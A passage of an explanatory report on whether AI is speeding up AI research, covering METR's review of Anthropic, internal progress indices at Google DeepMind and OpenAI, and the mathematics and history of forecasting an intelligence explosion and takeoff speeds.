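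Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's staff did not all agree on how to interpret the evidence.

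### How much faster individual researchers work

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the newest internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be poorly calibrated.

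Counts of computer code are more objective but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies that individual productivity more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

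How much faster coding speeds up research depends on the weight of coding in research and on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to (coding)^a × (other work)^(1−a), where a is the weight of coding. If coding becomes eight times as productive and the researcher divides the day as before, output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2 if a is one third and about 2.8 if a is one half. This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If research instead needs the two in fixed proportions, and each used to take half the day, even instant coding would only double output. In that case, if researchers produced eight times as much code, most of it would go unused.

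Anthropic's estimate was lower than Kwa's. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It had become less sure of this because models were doing so well on its most concrete tests that further improvement no longer showed.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

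Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but both could be right. AI's contribution may have grown during the autumn, and it could also have mattered earlier without raising the trend. Because ideas get harder to find, AI labour might have kept the lab's progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed, which would appear as a straight line on an index.

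OpenAI's index gives an intermediate result. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling in the length of task AI can complete, which would make the doubling time about 3.7 months at the higher rate and 4.3 months at the lower one. The two rates differ by about 17%, and some of that difference may come from the two versions of the index rather than from a change in pace.

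### What OpenAI's agents do all day

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. In *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, OpenAI estimates that agents complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success varies widely with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks complete can also contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

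Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and those of the heaviest tenth of users cost $23,000 or more. Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5.

These numbers measure activity, and several agents running in parallel can log many workdays without producing much research, as KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* points out about OpenAI's earlier September report. In that report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers also had more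 computing power by then. None of the figures measures how many experiments led to a better model.

OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff is more informative because respondents said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone indifferent to the first trade thinks 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, which equates the agents to about two thirds more staff. The second trade equates them to about 43% more computing power. The answers are hypothetical, but they imply gains far below 12-fold. Researchers also said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship models, still came mostly from people.

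### Benchmarks and real tasks

Naam uses the OpenAI and Google figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does at work. Claims that AI can complete tasks of many hours are usually based on METR's task-length measure. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks that would take a person 30 to 40 hours. Naam finds that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment in AI's favour for impossible tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that, at the same 80% standard, estimates based on Anthropic's index are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

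Part of this gap comes from how each source measures human time. METR measures a task's length by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

The choice of success rate also makes a large difference. Since OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, the task length at which they succeed half the time must be around two or three hours, roughly ten times the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. Neither threshold suits every purpose, because an agent that fails half the time is useful if a researcher can quickly tell when it has failed, but can be worse than nothing otherwise.

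Much of what remains probably comes from the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and real work has other requirements. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers examined fixes in March 2026 that AI agents had written for a well-known set of software problems. The software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress on tasks with harder-to-check answers may have sped up less than progress on its headline measures. METR says its estimate for Anthropic could be too high for the same reason.

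Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would not matter much if AI's abilities were still doubling every four months, because AI would close it in less than two years. But Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied.

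That comparison has its own weakness, because people choose which tasks to give an agent, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed their choices as the agents improved. If they now assign harder or vaguer tasks, the success rate on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Five months is also a short time to infer a trend from. Naam's data are good evidence that researchers still have to supervise AI closely, but weaker evidence of how quickly that is changing.

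### Computing power and other explanations

AI companies have been spending more on almost everything at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI labour. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. METR rules out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation. Spending on staff, data and experiments could still have grown faster.

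A single large model can also look like a change in trend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) considers why Anthropic's Mythos scored so far above expectations. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger. A company that jumps ahead in size gets some of next year's progress early and cannot repeat the jump at the same rate. Todd thought this was one of the two most plausible explanations, and more plausible than a tripling of researchers' productivity. Growth continued after Mythos in later internal models, which weakens his case, but METR itself thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

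Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several capability measures that seems to coincide with the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method of this kind can speed up progress for a few years before its gains run out. If something similar happened in late 2025, the data would look much like the early part of a feedback loop.

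### Discoveries and productivity outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research in general, the effect might also appear in public records. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tested this in August by looking for changes of slope in long-running counts of discoveries. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much internet traffic, had 39 reported flaws by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. The number of flaws that attackers were known to have used grew much more slowly, although such records lag behind discovery.

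Mathematics also appeared to have accelerated, though it was hard to measure by how much. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main public repository rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but paper counts are a poor measure of discovery. In June, James Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* found that papers on the same repository did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before.

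Algorithmic progress matters most for the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. METR tracked seven measures of it, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Companies may have been keeping their best algorithms secret, so these measures could miss some progress.

One of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, changed sharply within months. It describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024 in total, to about 2.3713. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. This is strong evidence that AI can now make major discoveries in a field where progress had been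 very slow. It is weaker evidence about the speed of AI development, since a better exponent for enormous matrices does not necessarily reduce the computation needed for AI training. The flat trend up to August also gave little indication of the October result.

Figures for the whole economy show no acceleration yet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, partly because of investment in AI. Productivity is the better test, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive.

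The absence of a productivity boom is only weak evidence against acceleration inside AI companies. These companies employ a tiny share of the workforce, they keep some of their best models to themselves, and other firms take time to reorganise around a new technology. The productivity figures do count against the view that AI is already transforming work in general.

### From a doubled pace to a takeoff

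Even if the pace of AI progress doubled only once, a ten-year forecast of AI capabilities would have to cover as much progress as 20 years at the old rate. But an intelligence explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising, and a comparison of two periods cannot show whether an increase happened once or will continue.

If AI does a share f of research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research runs 1/(1−f) times as fast. Automating half of the work doubles the pace, automating three quarters quadruples it, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Each further doubling requires AI to take over half of the remaining work. If the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, the speed-up will grow quickly. If some are much harder to automate, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing, it will stop growing. OpenAI's researchers generally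 think they still choose ideas better than AI does, though one who works on the early stages of training doubted that this would last.

A speed-up that occurs while people still do part of the research also leaves the returns parameter r uncertain. It could come from a large increase in effort with poor returns or a modest increase with good returns, and only good returns would let the loop sustain itself. Anthropic's acceleration happened while the industry's chip supply was also growing, so it does not show what would happen in a software-only explosion.

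METR thinks there is a significant risk of faster acceleration. It saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Another year of evidence would make it much clearer whether progress is accelerating. If the pace in late 2027 were three or four times the old one, a slow starting period or one unusually large model could not easily explain it. A fall back towards 1.2 times the old pace would suggest that Anthropic had mostly been catching up.

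## How forecast errors grow as progress speeds up

Forecasts of accelerating progress are very sensitive to the growth exponent ε, which measurements from late 2026 leave uncertain. The growth law dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where A is software efficiency, applies once AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so the dates below count from that point.

### A small mistake in the exponent

Set A to 1 at the start and call the starting growth rate g. The growth law then has an exact solution:

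A(t) = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε)

As ε approaches zero, this becomes ordinary exponential growth, e^(gt). The table shows how many times better software would be than at the start. It uses a g of 0.154 a month, which would make software twice as good every 4.5 months if growth never sped up.

| Months | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.64 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
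| 12 | 6.3 | 15 | 173 |

If two forecasters put ε at 0.3 and 0.5, their forecasts would differ by only 3% after three months, which is far too small a gap to see in data on AI progress. After a year, the forecaster using 0.3 would predict a 15-fold improvement and the one using 0.5 would predict a 173-fold improvement. A month later, the first forecast would be 21-fold, and the second would have no value because its formula has reached infinity.

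Writing the solution as a series makes the reason clearer:

ln A = gt + ε(gt)²/2 + ε²(gt)³/3 + …

The first term is steady growth and does not involve ε. The exponent ε appears only in terms that depend on the square and higher powers of time, so it barely matters while gt is small. At three months, gt is 0.46, and an ε of 0.3 adds about 3% to the forecast. At 12 months, with ε at 0.5, the terms containing ε make up almost two thirds of the logarithm. Two curves can therefore fit early data equally well and still be far apart a year later.

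An error in the starting rate g matters less, at least under steady growth. The logarithm of an exponential forecast is gt, so a 10% error in g makes the logarithm 10% wrong at every date, and the absolute error in the logarithm grows linearly with time. The forecast is off by about 20% after one year and 45% after two. But if ε is 0.39, the same error in g makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 2.15 after one year.

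A small error δ in the starting growth rate g shifts ln A by tδ under steady growth and by tδ/(1 − εgt) under accelerating growth. The denominator is the fraction of the time to the singularity that remains. When three quarters of that time has passed, the error shifts ln A four times as much as it would under steady growth.

### Dates near the threshold

The formula reaches infinity at

T = 1/(εg)

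At an ε of 0.39, T is 16.7 months. The earlier figure of 19 months for the same exponent assumed that the first doubling takes exactly 4.5 months. Fixing the starting growth rate instead shortens the first doubling to 3.9 months, because growth speeds up during it. The choice of convention moves the forecast date by more than two months, though few readers would notice which one a forecast used.

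Because T depends on 1/ε, the forecast date becomes very sensitive to errors in ε as ε approaches zero. T is 65 months when ε is 0.1 and 54 years when ε is 0.01. An error of 0.01 in ε moves the date by about 13 days when ε is near 0.39, and by more than six months when ε is near 0.1.

Unlike infinite efficiency, a thousandfold improvement in software and a tenfold increase in the pace of progress are milestones that people could observe. The table uses the same formula to compare how long each would take to reach.

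| ε | Months to a thousandfold improvement | Months to a tenfold pace | Months to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.39 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 58 | 65 |
| 0 | 45 | Never | Never |
| −0.1 | 65 | Never | Never |

Lowering ε from 0.1 to −0.1 doubles the time software takes to improve a thousandfold, and progress that would have become ten times faster in five years never does. Near the threshold, forecasts of how good software will get are therefore much less sensitive to ε than forecasts of whether progress will speed up.

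At high values of ε, forecasting when software will reach a given level is more useful than forecasting its level on a given date. With ε at 0.5, all three milestones fall within about six weeks of one another. A forecaster who was unsure whether ε was 0.3 or 0.5 could still say that a thousandfold improvement would take between 13 and 19 months, but could only say that software after 12 months would be between 15 and 173 times today's level.

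Published estimates of the returns parameter r fall on both sides of the threshold. Tadepalli collects several from different research fields. Since ε equals β(r − 1), each estimate implies a date in the simple growth law. The table uses β = 1.01 for every field, although β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, probably varies between fields.

| Basis of the estimate | r | Months to the singularity |
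|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Never |
| Recent gains in AI efficiency | 1.07 | 92 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 32 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 25 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 7 |

Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07, and a small change in the data would push it below 1. He divides the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92, by the growth rate of research labour, 0.86, both in natural-log units a year. If research labour had grown at 0.95, r would be 0.97 and no explosion would follow. His range for labour growth is 0.64 to 1.15, and his range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02. The labour data also run mostly from late 2022, while the efficiency data cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

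Tadepalli's median estimates of r for efficiency and for capability are both above 1, but the median of the lower of the two, which decides whether an explosion happens, is 0.99. He sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07, given how uncertain the data are. In the growth law, however, progress slows down at 0.99 and runs away at 1.07. He also warns that although 49% of his simulations end in an explosion, this is not the probability of one, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence rather than to express how likely each value is.

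### Why the average wait is infinite

Li and colleagues calculated how uncertainty about r affects the expected date of the singularity, using the distribution behind their 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If r does exceed 1, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though the singularity is certain to come in these cases.

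The wait is longer than t only if ε is positive but smaller than 1/(gt). When t is large, the chance of this is roughly the width of that range multiplied by ε's probability density at zero. Doubling t halves the width, so it also roughly halves the chance, a pattern statisticians call a 1/t tail. With the figures that Li and colleagues use, the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.7/t for long waits, which comes to 7% for 10 years, 3.6% for 20 and 1.8% for 40.

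An average weights each possible wait by its probability. Waits of 10 to 20 years add about six months to the average. Waits of 20 to 40 years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add about six months too. Every later doubling adds the same amount, so the average is infinite.

If a simulation draws thousands of random values of ε and averages the resulting dates, the average will depend on how many values it drew or where it cut off the longest waits. The median and the chance of passing a particular date do not have this problem. Including the 26% chance that r is 1 or less, these figures give about a 31% chance of no singularity within ten years.

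The average is infinite only if ε can take values just above zero. If experiments showed that r is at least 1.1, the longest possible wait in the smooth model would be a little over five years. This would require only good evidence that r is not close to 1, not a precise estimate. The longest waits are also unrealistic because the world would build many more chips over several decades, and the fixed-chip model would no longer apply.

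### Davidson's 2023 estimates

An older and much more detailed model is also sensitive to inputs that nobody can measure. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumed that what AI can do depends on the effective computing power used in the largest training run. This is the money spent, multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys and by the quality of the software. In the model, a takeoff runs from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training the first, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

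The length of the takeoff is the distance divided by the speed. In a simple version of the model, rising human investment alone increased effective computing power about threefold a year, and the takeoff lasted eight years. Adding further bottlenecks lengthened it to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and the wider economy shortened it to five years, and drawing all the inputs at random lowered the median to about three years. These changes to the model moved the estimate by as much as a factor of four, without any new observations of AI.

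Davidson also varied the input he later ranked as most important, the computing power needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His main distribution had a median of 10^36 operations, assuming 2020 algorithms. He then repeated the simulation with a median of 10^31, which is 100,000 times smaller.

| Result | 10^36 operations | 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff length, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
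| Takeoff length, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff length, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054 |

The lower requirement brought full automation forward by about ten years but shortened the median takeoff by only 14 months. The uncertainty within each column is far greater than the difference between the columns. With the higher requirement, the 90th percentile for takeoff length is about 16 times the 10th.

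Changing all the inputs together had a still larger effect. In one scenario from the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, which sets out the model in detail, the takeoff lasts 5 years with best-guess inputs, 0.4 years with inputs chosen to favour a fast takeoff, and 27 years with inputs chosen to favour a slow one.

A forecaster who is right about the requirement for full automation but underestimates the distance will also predict too short a takeoff and too late a date for full automation. If AI that can do 20% of tasks turns out to be much easier to train than expected, the takeoff starts earlier and lasts longer. Full automation still arrives sooner, because partly capable AI has had more time to speed up research.

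The distribution of takeoff lengths is also lopsided. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the same model, gives a median of 2.9 years but a mean of 5.1, because a minority of very long takeoffs pull up the mean.

Davidson widened the range of takeoff lengths from his simulation because it assumed that capabilities improve continuously and that AI is deployed as soon as it is ready. Allowing for sudden jumps made very short takeoffs more likely, and allowing for delays made long ones more likely. He kept his median at about three years but moved the 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3 and the 90th from 12.5 to 20, which made the ratio between them more than four times as large. Many published forecasts give only a simulated range, which accounts for mistakes about the inputs but not mistakes in the model.

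### Uncertainty that comes from chance

Smooth models leave out the randomness of discovery. If discoveries arrive at random, even a forecaster who knew g and ε exactly could not predict the date of the singularity. In Li and colleagues' model, each improvement multiplies software efficiency by the same factor, and the wait for the next improvement is random, with an average that shrinks as software gets better. With ε at 0.39 and the initial pace held fixed, the uncertainty about the date depends on the size of that factor.

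| Size of each improvement | Average months to the singularity | 5%–95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

When progress comes in a few large steps, a single early or late breakthrough can change the arrival date by months. This makes both early and late arrivals more likely than with hundreds of small steps, where good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If the steps also vary in size, arrival times become even more spread out relative to their average.

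Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would take 17 months to become ten times as fast. Li and colleagues show that this figure matches the mean time for nine random doublings, so a forecaster who quotes it alone leaves out the spread around it.

Uncertainty about r makes a long wait for the singularity much more likely than bad luck alone does. If r is known to be 1.39 and improvements come as doublings, the chance that bad luck delays the singularity by more than ten years is less than one in a billion, because a whole decade would have to pass with hardly any discoveries. Uncertainty about r raises the chance of such a wait to 7%. More data can reduce this uncertainty, but not the randomness in when discoveries happen.

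### The time remaining

In Li and colleagues' model, a forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms as the event gets closer, but not relative to the time remaining. With ε at 0.39, each doubling of software cuts all later waits to about 76% of their previous length, so the rest of the process is a scaled-down copy of the whole, with the same relative spread.

If improvements come as doublings, the average time left until the singularity is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and the 5%–95% range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times it. The range is about 10 to 32 months when software takes 4.5 months to double, two to seven months when it takes one month, and two to seven days when it takes a day. The upper end is more than three times the lower end at every stage.

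The forecast date also changes over time. Each doubling moves the expected date earlier by one expected doubling time. Between doublings it moves a day later each day, because in this model a long wait is no sign that the next doubling is close. These shifts occur even though every forecast was correct given what was known at the time.

Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a response in place and wants to be 95% sure of finishing before the singularity. It must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months (12 divided by 2.148, the exact lower end of the range). The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government is already too late to be 95% sure. Even if it started immediately, it would have a 14% chance of not finishing in time.

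A six-month response would have to start before the expected doubling time fell below 2.8 months, which happens after two doublings, or about eight months on average. Smaller improvements would allow more delay. If each were only 1%, the government could wait about four months before starting its twelve-month response. In every case, the response would need to start earlier if it had to be ready before progress became ten times as fast, rather than before the singularity.

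Li and colleagues conclude that a plan based on their model should depend on the current doubling time, not on a calendar date. For example, a government could commit to act once the doubling time fell below six months. It would then need to measure the doubling time accurately, but it would not need to predict any dates.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell that growth is accelerating. Their observer has unrealistically good information, seeing every improvement as it arrives and knowing both the rate at which improvements came at the start and exactly how much faster each one would come if growth were accelerating. After a set number of improvements, the observer must decide whether growth is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

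Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate, which equals ε times the logarithm of the improvement factor. For small values of ℓ, the number of improvements the observer needs is approximately

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate differs between the two hypotheses by kℓ. The evidence in a single waiting time grows with the square of that difference, so the total over n improvements is proportional to ℓ²n³. The observer can decide once this total passes a fixed level, so the number of improvements needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3).

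Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law. When steps are already small, the time an observer needs to decide shrinks with the cube root of the step size. Smaller improvements each carry less evidence, but they arrive more often. If the steps become eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many of them, but they arrive eight times as often, so the decision takes about half as long.

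| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months to a decision | Months then left, 5%–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 4.4–6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 0.85–2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.08–0.64 |

If improvements come as doublings, by the time the observer can be confident, progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start and the singularity is less than three months away. In all four cases, a twelve-month response that began when the observer decided would almost certainly finish too late.

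Real observers would have a harder task. They would not know the starting rate exactly, which Li and colleagues think, but have not proved, would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. They also would not know how strong the acceleration might be. If they know only that ε might be positive, no test with a fixed number of observations can guarantee a low error rate, because ε could always be close enough to zero for the two kinds of growth to look the same. Such small values of ε also make the average wait infinite. Observers who checked after every improvement would raise more false alarms, so they would need a stricter standard of evidence.

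In other ways, real observers would have an advantage, because the law limits only what someone can learn from the timing of improvements. A laboratory could also look at how much of its research AI does without help, or experimentally vary the number of AI researchers and measure the effect on progress. Such evidence might reveal a strong feedback loop well before the growth curve did.

### How real AI differs from the models

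These results are proofs about equations, and whether they apply to AI depends on how well the equations describe it. For example, the 74% chance that r exceeds 1 is correct if the published range Li and colleagues started from is right, but their calculation provides no evidence for that range.

The model of random improvements assumes that ε never changes, that improvements are independent of each other, and that none is a step backwards. It also leaves out shortages of chips or data. In the real world, a large discovery may lead to a series of others, which would make improvements arrive in clusters and could leave the date of the singularity less certain than the model implies. If shortages appeared later, they would lower ε, and a forecast based on the early pace would then predict a singularity that never came.

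The model's results depend heavily on the size of each improvement, but the data don't clearly show what counts as one improvement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an AI model, in 372 groups of related results, and withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting discoveries could reasonably have recorded 722, 719 or 372. Similarly, a new training method in AI research might count as one large improvement or dozens of small ones, and the model gives very different warning times for the two.

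The claim that relative uncertainty never shrinks also applies only to a forecaster who already knows ε and g. A real forecaster would learn about both as data came in, so total relative uncertainty could shrink for a while, until most of what remained was due to chance.

A singularity cannot happen if there is a fixed delay between developing an improvement and using it, as in the models with rounds of a minimum length. The singularity's date, the infinite average of that date and the formula for the time left would then not apply. Forecasts would still be very sensitive to r, however, because the logarithm of software efficiency is eventually multiplied by about r in every round, so an error in r compounds inside the exponent. Suppose software has already improved a thousandfold and rounds last three months. Over the next year, the logarithm would grow by a factor of about 3.7 if r is 1.39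 and about 2.9 if r is 1.3. The total improvement would be roughly 160 billion-fold in the first case and 370 million-fold in the second, a difference of more than 400 times. None of the published estimates is precise enough to tell these two values of r apart.

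## How forecasts have fared when trends changed

Small errors in a growth exponent can ruin a forecast even when the growth law is right, but forecasters have made larger errors when the law stopped applying. The best-known example is a forecast that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

### The 1960 population curve

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

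N = K/τ^k

N is the population, τ (tau) is the number of years left until a fixed date, and K and k are constants. The best fit put the date at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and k at 0.990. Under this fit, the population roughly doubles every time τ halves and becomes infinite when τ reaches zero. In the notation of the growth law, ε is 1/k, or about 1.01, well above the 0.39 implied by recent averages for AI software.

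The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by only about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the curve by arguing that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might become more productive and grow faster. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

They also tested the method on the past, and calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These tests all fall in the period when the pattern held, so they could not have shown that it was about to end, even though the forecast appeared to keep improving.

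| Year | World population on the 1960 curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than 30 years the population forecast looked too cautious. In 1987 Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the forecast curve in 1994, about halfway to the 2026 date.

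Forecasters could have detected the change much earlier from the growth rate than from the population level. On the curve, growth in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5% in 1960 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by 1990. It dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, almost 20 years before the population fell below the curve.

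*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the lack of any resource limit in the model. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but most of the slowdown happened because women had fewer children as incomes, schooling and access to contraception improved, not because of shortages. Von Foerster and his colleagues had urged governments to bring family size down to just above two children, and the world average has since fallen from about five to a little over two. People did what they recommended, though mostly for other reasons, and this is part of why their forecast failed.

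### Kremer's explanation

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason why population might have followed such a curve for so long. His model has three steps:

- Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, so Y = A p^α, with α below 1. Each extra person adds less output than the one before.
- Whenever income per person rises above subsistence, population grows until it falls back again. Income per person is A p^(α−1), so a constant income means that p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
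- Each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone can use the idea. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population.

The population's growth rate is then also proportional to population, so dp/dt = cp². This is the growth law with ε equal to 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster found.

Kremer tested the idea on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the others. As he expected, the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five regions, died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in population.

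The trend broke because the second step, in which people turned extra food into extra children, failed when richer families began to have fewer. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of the model, in which population growth rises with income at first and then falls. People kept producing new ideas, but these raised incomes instead of population, which weakened the feedback loop between ideas and population.

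The failure of von Foerster's 1960 forecast therefore doesn't show that accelerating growth is impossible. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay on von Foerster appeared on the SSC Podcast (2019), suggested that AI might restore it, because a company can turn money into AI researchers without waiting for the population to grow. He called the argument very speculative, but it implies that forecasters should watch whether extra output still pays for extra research effort.

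### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled two million years of estimated world output as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. In a 2008 article, he gave doubling times of about 250,000 years for hunting and gathering, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry.

Hanson estimates the next mode by assuming that the change to it will resemble the earlier ones. Farming doubled the economy about 280 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 280 gives about three weeks. He also observed that the economy had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, or about eight doublings. Eight doublings take 120 years at the industrial pace, so a new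 mode could begin this century. Hanson thinks the most likely cause is software copies of human brains, the subject of his book *The Age of Em*.

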